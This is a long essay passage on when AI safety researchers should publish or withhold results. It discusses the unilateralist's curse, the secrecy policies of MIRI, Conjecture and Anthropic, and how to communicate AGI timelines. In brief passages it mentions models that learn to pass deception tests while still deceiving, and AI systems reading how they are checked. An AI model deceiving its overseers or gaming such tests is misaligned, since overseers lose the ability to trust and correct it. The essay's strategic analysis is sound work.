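The maps may also arrive too late to matter. Byrnes thought it was "not crazy to hope" for a complete map of a primate brain in the 2020s and of a human brain in the 2030s. A software engineer at a laboratory that helped map a fruit fly's brain replied that even a mouse brain would optimistically take about a decade, because people still have to correct the maps by hand. The engineer thought whole primate brains might be mapped in the next few decades, and expected AGI to arrive well before anyone could run a copy of a whole brain on a computer. If AGI arrives before the maps too, connectomics will do little good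 and probably little harm.

A later critic was much more pessimistic about whole brain emulation, the attempt to run a copy of a person's brain on a computer. The critic agreed that a complete copy would be extremely valuable, because it would think like a human and have human values. But researchers would first learn to copy parts of the brain, and AI companies could use those parts to build something inhuman. The critic thought solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, and that a research programme would most likely stop in that range.

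Some researchers hope to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain with machine learning. The critic thought this would make things worse, because it's easier to train a component that works than one that works the way a human brain does. The copy of the brain would become more capable without becoming more human. The critic also doubted that a large project could keep its partial results secret for as long as necessary. One company, Flourish, reportedly has $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists wants to find the brain's "core algorithm".

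A programme that does harm until it fully succeeds may still be worth starting if success is likely enough. Suppose a complete emulation would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and there is a 30% chance that the programme stalls after producing results that bring transformative AI a year closer. If each year of earlier arrival adds 2 points of risk, the expected harm is 0.6 points, so the programme needs a 3% chance of complete success to break even. The critic evidently thinks the chance is too low, but others could accept every step of the argument and disagree about how likely success is.

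The critic conceded that AI developers have so far borrowed little from neuroscience, and suggested this was because neuroscientists haven't yet got far enough to produce anything worth borrowing. That's plausible, but it means the past record can't support the prediction. The critic also allowed that if a company like Flourish had already found the brain's learning algorithms, an emulation project would have few dangerous discoveries left to make, and racing to finish it could make sense.

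The critic gave Byrnes's case for connectomics a little credence, and the two agree about much of the danger. Byrnes, like the critic, thinks that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could build other brain-like AI, and that somebody probably would before anyone emulated a brain. They disagree mainly about whether better maps would provide that understanding. Researchers have already mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with more than 500 million connections, which allows some test of the question. If AI developers find nothing useful in the map over the next few years, that would support Byrnes's view.

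## Deciding what to publish and who may see it

The map of the mouse cortex is public, so anyone can search it for ideas. A researcher with a worrying result of her own can still choose who sees it and when.

Suppose the interpretability researcher with five harmless papers gets a sixth, more ambitious result. Neural networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by using each neuron for many concepts, which researchers call superposition, and she has found a way to untangle the concepts. Her method might help people spot deception inside a model, but it might also show developers how to build a much cheaper one. Making training ten times cheaper would save about 11 months, by the earlier conversion from efficiency to time, if nobody else would have had the idea. She expects somebody else to have it within three months, and she puts the chance that developers could get such a gain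 from her work at 2%. Telling everyone would therefore bring transformative AI forward by an average of 0.02 × 90, or 1.8 days.

### Choosing an audience

In April 2023 the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan recommended "differential publishing" for interpretability. They advised researchers to publish their work widely unless it could greatly advance capabilities, in which case they should show it to only a few trusted people at first.

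If a researcher keeps a result to herself, others can't misuse it, but they also can't correct it or build on it. Hobbhahn and Chan thought alignment would probably require many people to combine their approaches. They also thought people who intend to publish take more care to make their findings robust.

She could send a private document to a small circle of people who would benefit from it and whom she trusts not to pass it on. Hobbhahn and Chan expected most of the direct benefit to alignment to come from a fairly small community working on similar topics, so sharing the work privately might achieve a lot. But such circles usually exclude newcomers, and she would get no public credit.

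The next option is a specialist forum such as LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. These forums probably have a higher share of readers who care about alignment than any other public venue. But anyone can read them, and some posts reach many more people than their authors expect. A Twitter thread by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda spread one of his forum posts throughout the academic field.

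Academics rarely count a blog post as research, however good it is, so a researcher who needs a job or a grant has a reason to put a paper on arXiv, the free archive where most AI researchers post their work. A conference would bring more prestige and a wider audience, and might attract people who had never heard of alignment. But most of those extra readers would be more interested in making AI more capable, or would have careers that depend on it.

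With some invented figures, her options might look like this:

| Who can see the result | Share of the possible safety benefit | Expected acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Only the researcher | 10% | 0 days |
| Ten trusted people | 50% | 0.2 days |
| Readers of a specialist forum | 75% | 1.2 days |
| Anyone who follows arXiv | 90% | 1.7 days |
| A conference audience | 100% | 1.8 days |

She should compare what each step adds. Telling ten people gains 40 percentage points of the benefit and brings transformative AI a fifth of a day closer. Going on to the forum gains another 25 points but adds a full day. Once the paper is on arXiv, a conference adds only a tenth of a day, so she might as well submit it. On these figures, the hard decision is whether to go public at all. It's also the one she can't reverse, because people will have saved copies and anyone who remembers the idea can rebuild it.

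Some options fall between sharing work with a trusted circle and posting it on a public forum. One critic of open publication suggested invitation-only workshops and a private version of LessWrong, where authors would approve their readers and the readers would sign an agreement not to use the work to advance capabilities.

### What kind of result it is

Hobbhahn and Chan thought foundational insights were the riskiest to publish, because they can change how developers design or train models. They were less worried about methods that only detect something, such as probes, which read information from a model's internal activity. They saw very little risk in publishing another example of something already known. They advised researchers who are unsure to ask someone more senior.

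In *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares illustrated the difference with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic uses upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, so people know how large the error could be. It makes calculations safer but no faster, and Soares thought anyone who discovered something similar for AI should spread it widely. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat, and people can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability, but the theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. Soares thought a successful theory of alignment could resemble either one, and that it was very hard to predict what an insight would lead to five or ten years later.

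Some results are risky to publish even if they don't bring transformative AI closer. If a researcher publishes her best test for deception, developers may train their models to pass it, and those models may still deceive people in ways the test doesn't cover. Future AI systems may also read about how people check them. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore suggested keeping some tests in reserve, though they considered these risks much less important than the effect on capabilities.

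### Whether interpretability should stay open

Hobbhahn and Chan asked several other researchers for their opinions. Richard Ngo thought people should publish almost all interpretability work, because so many other things were more worrying. He suspected that most objections came from a moral rule against doing harm rather than an estimate of the effects.

Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, cared more about which projects people choose. He thought that if publishing a result would do more harm than good, its author should probably have worked on something else. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, said something similar and added that people who take on risky work shouldn't stand to profit from it. He also pointed out that many methods for making models easier to interpret make them perform worse, which is a good reason to publish those methods.

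Choosing safer projects helps only if people can recognise the dangerous ones beforehand, which Nanda admitted can be hard. For example, Anthropic's researchers could hardly have predicted what their description of induction heads would lead to.

Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, was much more worried about what would happen if interpretability succeeded. He thought that detecting deception reliably might require people to understand language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training it. Anyone who understood that much could probably also build far better models. He wanted safety researchers to agree on vetting and confidentiality rules early, because setting them up later would take time when they had the least to spare.

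Nanda also expected successful interpretability to help capabilities, but he thought it was far better on balance than most capabilities work. He wanted a large field that included academics, and he opposed secrecy because interpretability was still so bad that it needed more people. Although he and Bushnaq seem to agree that success would help capabilities, they seem to disagree about whether openness is worth the risk.

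In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares favoured keeping interpretability research open at first and making it private later. He guessed that the field wasn't yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would stunt its growth. But he expected that if the field became good enough to matter for safety, researchers would stumble on serious capability improvements before they made anyone safe. The research would have to become private before they found those improvements. He hoped for a network across organisations whose members would share their work with each other and promise not to use it to push the frontier. He also thought that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with people who openly publish capabilities research.

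One reader objected that Soares was treating interpretability as a search for one big insight, when it might be more like a software tool that improves because thousands of people use it and fix it. The reader would accept capabilities running six months ahead if, five years later, everyone could easily look inside their models. At the illustrative rate of 2 percentage points of risk per year, six months adds one point, so the tools would have to reduce the risk by more than that. This seems plausible if the tools work well and developers use them.

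Soares's plan also requires people to notice when to stop publishing, and stopping can reveal that their work has become secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. An interpretability group that published every month and then stopped would attract similar attention.

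### Publishing nothing, and worrying too much

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, thinks people should stop publishing ideas about AI altogether. She argues that alignment has to succeed before capabilities do, so a published result has to help alignment more than it helps capabilities. She thinks this almost never happens, because far more people work on capabilities and they have far more money. She also suspects that alignment researchers are better than capabilities researchers at working out what they need for themselves, so they gain less from other people's ideas.

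Leake rejects the usual excuses for publishing. She argues that drawing attention to an idea that is already public can still do harm, because most people aren't yet using it, and that warning readers an idea is dangerous also tells them it's powerful. She also doesn't accept a small effect as an excuse if it is in the wrong direction. She would like trusted researchers to share their work privately, but said there was no infrastructure for this. Until there is, she advises them to keep their ideas to themselves, or to stop thinking about AI if they find that too difficult.

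Her argument depends heavily on the claim that alignment researchers need each other's ideas less, but a small field working on a harder problem could easily need them more. Her point about direction applies only to people who already know which direction their work pushes in. If they don't, the likely size of each effect matters a great deal.

*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023) makes the opposite case. Anyone who works out how to build an aligned general intelligence will have to know how to build a general intelligence, so people who avoid everything with implications for capabilities will also avoid the most promising alignment work. Companies building powerful AI also can't use results that are hidden from them. The post argues that people would do more good if they stopped thinking about acceleration entirely.

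Steven Byrnes replied that this was a bad plan, since some work speeds up AI enormously for very little benefit. He decides case by case, which he finds stressful because he'll never know whether he was right. But he has a rule against publishing an idea if it is important and true and people will have to discover it on the way to AGI. Somebody else will publish it eventually, and then he can discuss it freely, so his silence only delays safety work. If other safety researchers need the idea to start a long series of experiments, though, even that delay may be a serious setback.

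Beginners can lose much more by worrying. One new researcher wrote a checklist for deciding whether alignment work was safe to publish, and later withdrew his strong support for it. He said he had been too inexperienced to judge this, and that trying never to advance capabilities, even slightly, had held back his progress. Nanda had told him that newcomers wildly overestimate the harm they can do. Even the advice to ask someone senior has a drawback, because many people are too shy to ask. Nanda said he would publish fewer posts himself if he had to show each one to Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability.

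The beginner had argued that publication is irreversible. Nanda answered that almost every internet comment is irreversible too, and that this matters only if the harm is also large. A more worried commenter, who thought the alignment field had already accelerated AI badly, agreed with Nanda about beginners. Their main concern was people with years of experience who had made progress on the big problems.

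People can also learn by trying capabilities ideas and then not publishing the rare one that works. One commenter recommended putting it in a filing cabinet and walking away. That is harder for doctoral students, who have to publish to advance, so the same commenter thought they should not start work that was critical to AGI.

### One release is enough

Dangerous results can get out too often even if everybody decides carefully and means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why. Suppose ten people have the same harmful result, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that its release would do good. All ten judge correctly with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that someone releases it. In general, if *N* people each have a probability *p* of making this mistake,

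**chance of release = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

The problem in this example is that the most optimistic person decides for everyone, even though nobody is selfish or biased towards publishing. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to pay too much, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

One of their examples is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause an explosion of unprecedented power. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

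Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone. The table shows how some possible rules would work for ten people who each have a 10% chance of misjudging a result, whether it's harmful or good:

| Rule | Chance that a harmful result gets out | Chance that a good result stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may release it | 65% | almost zero |
| At least two people must favour release | 26% | almost zero |
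| One chosen person decides | 10% | 10% |
| At least six people must favour release | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All ten must agree | almost zero | 65% |

Majority voting looks excellent here only because the errors are independent. Ten people who trained together and read the same forum will often make the same mistake, which a vote can't correct. If everyone has to agree, the curse works in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides.

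To hold a vote, the researcher has to tell the voters what she has found. If each of ten voters has a 99% chance of keeping the secret, there's a 10% chance that it leaks. If each has a 95% chance, the chance of a leak is 40%, which is worse than letting one person decide. To avoid telling them, she can imagine the vote and publish only if she thinks a majority of the people who could release the result would agree.

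She can also demand stronger evidence before she acts. In one version of their model, Bostrom and colleagues measure the estimated value of a release in units of the typical error. If only one person can act, she should do so if her estimate is above zero. If two people can, each should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1. Few researchers could do this calculation for a real paper, since they seldom know how many others have the same result. But they can easily follow the advice to be more cautious when more people could act.

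Existing institutions can help too. After two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could aid bioweapons development, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for easily misused information. In 1974 American biologists paused research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety, and agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February. Journals have less control in AI, where researchers can post papers themselves.

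It's also unclear who should get a vote. If only people who already have the result may vote, everyone who avoided the research because they thought it was dangerous is left out, so the voters will be too favourable to publication. In interpretability, the people most worried about advancing capabilities may have chosen another subject.

The main objection to deferring to peers is that the world owes a lot to people who defied theirs. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that the unilateralist's curse may have been useful when scholars were too deferential, because it offset their deference. Scientists now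 win prizes for being first, so there is less deference to offset.

One person's restraint achieves little if others don't share it. If the researcher is the only one of the ten who follows the rule, there is still a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine will release the harmful result. This is a reason to agree on rules in advance, and several organisations have written their own.

### MIRI's default of secrecy

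In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares then ran, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep these results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

Fear of helping capabilities was only one of MIRI's reasons for keeping research private. Soares thought that its early, half-confused ideas weren't much use to outsiders, and that explaining them took time away from research. He also reported that researchers had been avoiding whole areas of thought because an insight there might be dangerous to share. They said they could think more freely in private discussions where everyone knew that nothing would get out, because they could decide about publication later.

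Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism, and researchers elsewhere would lose ideas they could have built on. He still thought secrecy would speed up MIRI's work overall.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the main secret programme had "largely failed". Soares didn't know whether the cause was the difficulty of the problem, a flaw in the theory or MIRI's approach. Outsiders couldn't help him find out, since they hadn't seen the work. MIRI also kept most of its other research secret by default, though it published some theoretical work.

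A later project shows how secrecy can slow research. Thomas Kwa worked on a small team at MIRI from September 2022, with Soares as a part-time mentor, and described the experience in *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because the ideas were close to capabilities insights. The team needed his permission to pass on anything he did tell them. Because they were there to learn to think as he did, they could hardly tell which ideas were their own, and this discouraged them from sharing anything.

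Kwa thought the team had been "overly cautious with infosec" (information security). When they finally talked to an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier had he known about them. Kwa suggested staying open until a project starts to produce impressive results. He also blamed inexperience and poor communication for what went wrong.

By early 2024 MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research, mainly because it no longer expected technical work to succeed in time. MIRI didn't mention the secrecy default when it announced the change. One reader of *I Would Have Solved Alignment* thought MIRI had lost its leading place in AI safety partly because it had published so little.

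### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) set out a more detailed system that July. An infohazard is a risk from spreading true information, and the policy covered only information that could speed up AGI. Every project had to be secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while private information could go to named groups, such as another safety organisation. New technical work that could conceivably advance capabilities would normally start as secret.

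Besides protecting discoveries, the policy barred staff from telling outsiders that Conjecture was interested in using a published technique to train networks faster, because doing so would draw attention to the technique. Anyone who deliberately leaked such information would lose their job.

Conjecture justified the short lists with a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%.

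A private project could be made public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. This rule is close to the last row of the table above, so it protects well against a reckless release but may block many good ones. One reader disliked giving everyone a veto in an organisation that has to move fast. Another pointed out that the policy covered who decides but included little guidance on how to tell whether an idea is dangerous. Conjecture had planned to write better guidelines after a few months' trial.

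The coordinator who knew every secret was Connor Leahy, Conjecture's founder. According to his Wikipedia article, he ran the company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, which campaigns against the risks of superintelligence. It isn't clear whether the policy continued after he stopped running the company.

### Anthropic's early stance

Anthropic took a more open approach. It generally withheld its capabilities research to avoid speeding up the field, but published most of its other work. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic stressed its "steady stream of safety-oriented research". It didn't treat any research area as automatically safe to publish, and it formally reviewed difficult cases.

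This kind of policy is more practical than MIRI's because outsiders can check and use the safety research. But it depends on sorting the work correctly, and the paper on induction heads would have passed as safety research.

Anthropic also held back its first Claude model in 2022 and used it for safety research. Critics say that its leaders gave investors and staff the impression that it wouldn't push the frontier of capabilities, and that it later released models that did. One employee says he understood the early strategy as an intention to think carefully about releases, not as a promise to stay behind. He says the company later moved to explicit commitments about the risks of building and releasing each model. Even if a company keeps its training methods secret, rivals can learn from a released model what is possible.

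### Safety reasons and commercial ones

Companies also benefit commercially from keeping capabilities secret, so it is hard to infer their motives from what they withhold. When OpenAI withheld the size and training methods of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said competition was the more important reason at the time.

Google DeepMind reportedly tightened its publication rules in 2025, adding a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategically important. Six months is long enough in this market to protect a product well. It's an odd length for a safety rule, since a dangerous idea doesn't become safe to publish after six months unless other people have found it by then.

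Anthropic's redactions to METR's report in 2026 are harder to interpret, because someone who wanted AI to slow down and someone who wanted to stay ahead might both wish to avoid helping other developers. METR had already seen the evidence in private, which fits the advice to show risky material to a few trusted people. But METR doesn't sell AI models, so showing it the evidence did Anthropic little commercial harm.

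How much secrecy delays transformative AI depends partly on whether whoever found the idea still uses it. If the interpretability researcher doesn't publish or use her discovery, nobody benefits from it. But a company that finds a way to train models 1.5 times as efficiently will normally use it at once, even if it keeps the method secret. If that company is likely to build transformative AI first, its secrecy hardly delays transformative AI and mostly affects how far behind its rivals are.

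Whether a company publishes its safety research is stronger evidence of its motives. A method that makes models both safer and more pleasant to use is worth money, and a company that publishes it gives up some of that money. A company that keeps it secret can't easily claim safety as the reason, because the method would make other developers' models safer too. Publishing is still imperfect evidence, because safety work also benefits the company commercially by impressing customers and attracting researchers.

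Some companies publish capabilities research for commercial reasons. DeepSeek did so with its reasoning model, and Moonshot with the design behind Kimi K3. A company that is behind has fewer secrets worth protecting, and can win users and recruits by being open. This limits what the leading companies can achieve through secrecy, because a rival that rediscovers a method may publish it.

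## Speaking in public about timelines and missing capabilities

Publication policies mostly cover research results, but a researcher can also reveal sensitive information in an interview or a forum comment by saying how near she thinks transformative AI is, what current systems still lack, or which approach worries her.

In 2023 Kaj Sotala wrote on a forum that he had reasons to think AGI might not be as near as many people in AI safety believed, but that he wasn't sure whether to publish them. His reasons amounted to a list of abilities that an AGI would need and on which he saw no progress. A list clear enough to convince people would probably also get some of them working on the missing abilities.

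Staying silent had downsides too. If AGI was further away than people thought, some alignment researchers were making serious strategic mistakes, and other people were suffering needless anguish. Knowing which capabilities were missing might also help with planning. For example, if existing methods were going to produce many limited AI services that could help detect a dangerous AGI, safety researchers might want to promote open-source language models instead of opposing them.

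Sotala considered the argument that somebody else would soon say the same things anyway. He noticed that, if so, publishing would do less good as well as less harm. He still thought the argument weakly favoured publishing, since sparing people anguish a little earlier is worth something.

### Four ways to say less

One reader suggested that Sotala tell only a few trustworthy people, such as capable alignment researchers who seemed to be planning badly. Sotala replied that this would help somewhat with one of the downsides, and only for a small part of the field. Sharing privately works better for a technical result, which few people could use anyway, than for a date, which matters to everyone who is choosing a career or deciding whether to start a ten-year project.

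Another reader thought he could say that he saw many obstacles and preferred not to name them. This would change people's minds a little, though less than seeing the list would. It is easy and fairly safe, but listeners have to take a lot on trust.

A third option is to correct other people's mistakes. One reader found that many arguments for AGI being near contain errors that anyone can point out without offering a new idea. For example, writing 90% of a company's code isn't the same as doing 90% of its engineering. This is probably the best of the four options, but it isn't enough to establish Sotala's conclusion. Refuting a bad argument for AGI in 2027 doesn't show that AGI will come later, and the most convincing refutation is often to name something AI can't do.

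Finally, Sotala could publish only what the companies already know. A reader who had talked to people at DeepMind, OpenAI and universities was sure they had plenty of ideas for improving capabilities. This reader suggested showing the list to someone in those circles and publishing whatever that person found unoriginal. But if an item is original, Sotala will have told a capabilities researcher about it. That researcher may also not know what other teams are doing, which has become more likely as companies have grown more secretive.

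Companies may also know about an idea without knowing that it matters. One reader thought a major obstacle to progress was that nobody could tell how much an idea would help without an expensive large-scale test. If so, a list of twenty plausible gaps is less useful to a developer than a remark about which gap is serious. Sotala could then publish a long, unranked list fairly safely, but people would need the ranking to judge how far away AGI is.

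Another reader questioned whether a list of missing abilities was what people needed to make better forecasts. Two people can agree that AI learns poorly from experience and still disagree by 20 years about how long that will take to fix.

### Warnings that can't be specific

People who warn about catastrophe have a similar problem. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, points out that the most direct way to show AI could kill everyone is to describe concretely how, but that a convincing description makes it more likely to happen. Instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would be much more convincing than saying a superintelligence might invent one, but nobody should publish them. Nielsen had heard an AI investor complain that pessimists never explain in convincing detail how things would go wrong. He understood the frustration but thought the vagueness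 was "something to celebrate and preserve".

A detailed story is also limited to what a human can think of, so it can't show what a much more intelligent system would do. And some listeners will reject the whole warning because they don't believe one step. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks many people dismiss the danger altogether because they find it implausible that an AI would escape human control. He thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligent systems would give to whoever uses them.

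Nielsen's argument is strongest for weapons, where the details themselves are dangerous, but people shouldn't use it to justify being vague about everything else. Someone can explain why she expects AI to automate research by 2028, or how a company's incentives could lead it to ignore a safety test, without helping anyone build anything.

He also notes that a convincing enough warning can prevent what it predicts. If someone around 1940 had published a convincing argument that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build the bomb. Similarly, if a forecast of AGI in 2028 frightens governments into a slowdown, the forecaster will look wrong.

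The usual remedy is to state the condition a forecast depends on. A forecaster might give a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 if nobody slows AI down, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that date out. Her overall forecast is 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. People who hear only one of these figures can badly misjudge her view. Even professionals forget to specify which one they mean. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that some of them had explicitly assumed no slowdowns, although their supplementary materials implied that their forecasts allowed for them. Their forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

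Nielsen would like people to stop quoting a "probability of doom" because he has heard people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own choices couldn't change it. One critic replied that people sensibly ask whether their country is winning a war, even though the answer depends on what the country does. The critic also thought many people do too little because they underestimate the risk, and that quoting a number can correct this. Both have a point, and a forecaster can satisfy both by saying what the number would be if people acted differently.

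### Learning from an unexplained number

Suppose a listener has a 40% credence that AGI will arrive within ten years, and a well-informed person says he sees obstacles but won't name them. How far she should change her mind depends on how much more likely he would be to say this if AGI were more than ten years away than if it were closer.

| He would say this more often if AGI is over ten years away, by a factor of | Her new credence in AGI within ten years |
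|---|---|
| 1.1 (he always says such things) | 38% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 (he has an excellent record) | 12% |

For the middle row, her odds start at 40 to 60. Halving them gives 20 to 60, which is a probability of 25%.

The factor depends mostly on the speaker. She should use a larger one if his past forecasts were good, and a smaller one if he has something to gain, such as a rival method to promote. If she could see his list, she might move much further than 25%, or not at all if she knows that somebody solved the main problem on it last month. Because she can't see the list, she also can't tell him that the problem has been solved.

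Hints from several people are hard to combine. If three people independently see obstacles and each hint deserves a factor of 2, her credence falls to 8%. If all three are thinking of the same obstacle, which they heard about in the same talk, it should stay at 25%. She can't tell which case she is in unless they give their reasons, though she could ask whether they have discussed it with each other.

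A speaker can partly solve this by committing to the reasons without revealing them. He can leave the list with someone trustworthy, or publish a hash of it, a short code computed from the text that lets him prove later what he wrote. This lets him build a record, though it won't help anyone judge his forecast today.

The METR study of Anthropic is the most important recent case of withheld reasons, and the withheld reasons pointed towards an earlier date. The public version leaves out METR's specific evidence that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training computation, according to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026).

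The estimate of AI's effect also depends heavily on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. By METR's benchmark index, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast if the guess is right, but about 1.4 times as fast if the true share is 40%. Under METR's other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

The AI 2027 forecasters moved their forecasts much earlier, and the METR report was their biggest single reason. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports that by 10 November all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also noted that the speed-up was surprising, since even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than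 a 4% chance of one so large by November.

Updating on the report was reasonable, because METR's staff had seen the evidence and labelled their guesses as guesses. But ten new forecasts based on that one report shouldn't count as ten separate opinions.

This case also differs from Sotala's. To explain their view, someone who thinks AGI is far away would have to reveal what doesn't work yet, while someone who thinks it's near may have to reveal what does work, which is usually more useful to a rival. So the forecasters with the best private reasons to expect AGI soon may be the least able to explain why.

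### Talking as if AGI were near

One person replied that Sotala should worry less about conveying his credence accurately and more about what his words would make people do. In this person's view, people who hear that AGI is near will work on safety projects that would be worthwhile anyway, with some harm to their reputation, mental health and savings, while people who hear that it isn't near will feel free to wait. The respondent thought that the public can take in only one simple message at a time and that wrongly believing AGI can be built safely is the worse mistake, and therefore proposed acting and speaking as if AGI is near unless there is extremely strong evidence that it isn't.

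Another reader called this dishonest and thought it would backfire. It isn't much harder to say "there's a substantial probability of AGI in the next ten years", and the people who most need convincing are good at noticing when someone is pretending to know the date.

The proposal would also make the message uninformative. If researchers say "AGI is near" whether they believe it's three years away or thirty, a listener who knows this should ignore them. That would be a disaster if AGI really did become near, because researchers would have no way left to tell people.

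The assumption that the work would be worthwhile anyway is also doubtful. Somebody who expects AGI in two years won't begin research that takes ten, or train students who will be useful in six. Nate Soares thought alignment might depend on this kind of slow work. If AGI turns out to be 20 years away, false urgency will have kept people from starting that work in the years when they could have.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) thinks something like this loss of credibility has already happened. He complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, used language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He says it was clear even then that a backlash would follow. Amodei isn't a neutral judge, because he runs a company that such measures would have restrained.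 The people he criticises may also have believed what they said, and if so, the lesson is more about their evidence and tone than their honesty.

A simple message can usually also be true. The best argument for simplicity is that careful messages get simplified anyway. One of Sotala's readers pointed out that large social changes from AI less capable than AGI are more likely than AGI itself, whatever one thinks about dates. Someone who wants people to prepare can talk about those changes without exaggerating.

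### AI 2027 and its title

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wrote it because they knew of no good scenarios that followed events all the way through. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, and many took the title to be a firm prediction.

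*AI 2027* wasn't meant as a median forecast. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on it. The team kept 2027 because it was still his mode, the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other team members had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

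The mode and the median can easily be years apart. Here is an invented forecast made in 2025:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 15% | 38% |
| 2029 | 12% | 50% |
| Later or never | 50% | – |

In one forecast, 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, but there's an 82% chance that it arrives in some other year, and the median is the end of 2029. Such forecasts often have a long tail because many things, such as a war over Taiwan, could delay AI by years, while few could speed it up by as much. One reviewer of AI 2027 noted that a story built from the most plausible next step at each stage leaves out all such accidents. The reviewer predicted that people would look back and think the story had been too fast, and wished AI 2027 had warned about this more prominently.

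That is roughly what happened in the winter of 2025–26, when newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of humanity. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group replied that it had never been confident about 2027, and that several papers had compared its old mode with its new median. Some had also mistaken Lifland's settings on the group's website for Kokotajlo's opinion. The group accepted part of the blame, because it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently. It also published a history of both men's medians for AGI, from which these are taken:

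| When they held the view | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (AI 2027 appears) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's forecast actually changed by two to three years after publication, and Lifland's by about four. Lifland's forecast had moved 29 years in the opposite direction between 2021 and April 2025, but that attracted no headlines because there was no well-known date to compare it with.

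The precise scenario also had the advantage that people could check it, which they could not have done with a warning that AI might become dangerous fairly soon. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure the group later raised.

The group's view then moved back towards the original date. In November 2026 its members gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They published this estimate in a post subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The Chinese report on the post had a more cautious headline, in which a superhuman AI researcher "may" arrive next year. Readers who remember only the subtitle will again be more certain than the group is. An intelligence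 explosion in 2027 would not show that people were right to read the original title as a firm prediction.

### Anthropic's forecast

Anthropic made its best-known forecast in March 2025, when it advised the White House on AI policy. The forecast was about "powerful AI", meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei compares this to a country of geniuses in a datacentre, with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

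In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Greenblatt noticed that the company and its chief executive had stated the forecast in several different strengths:

| Source | Wording | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
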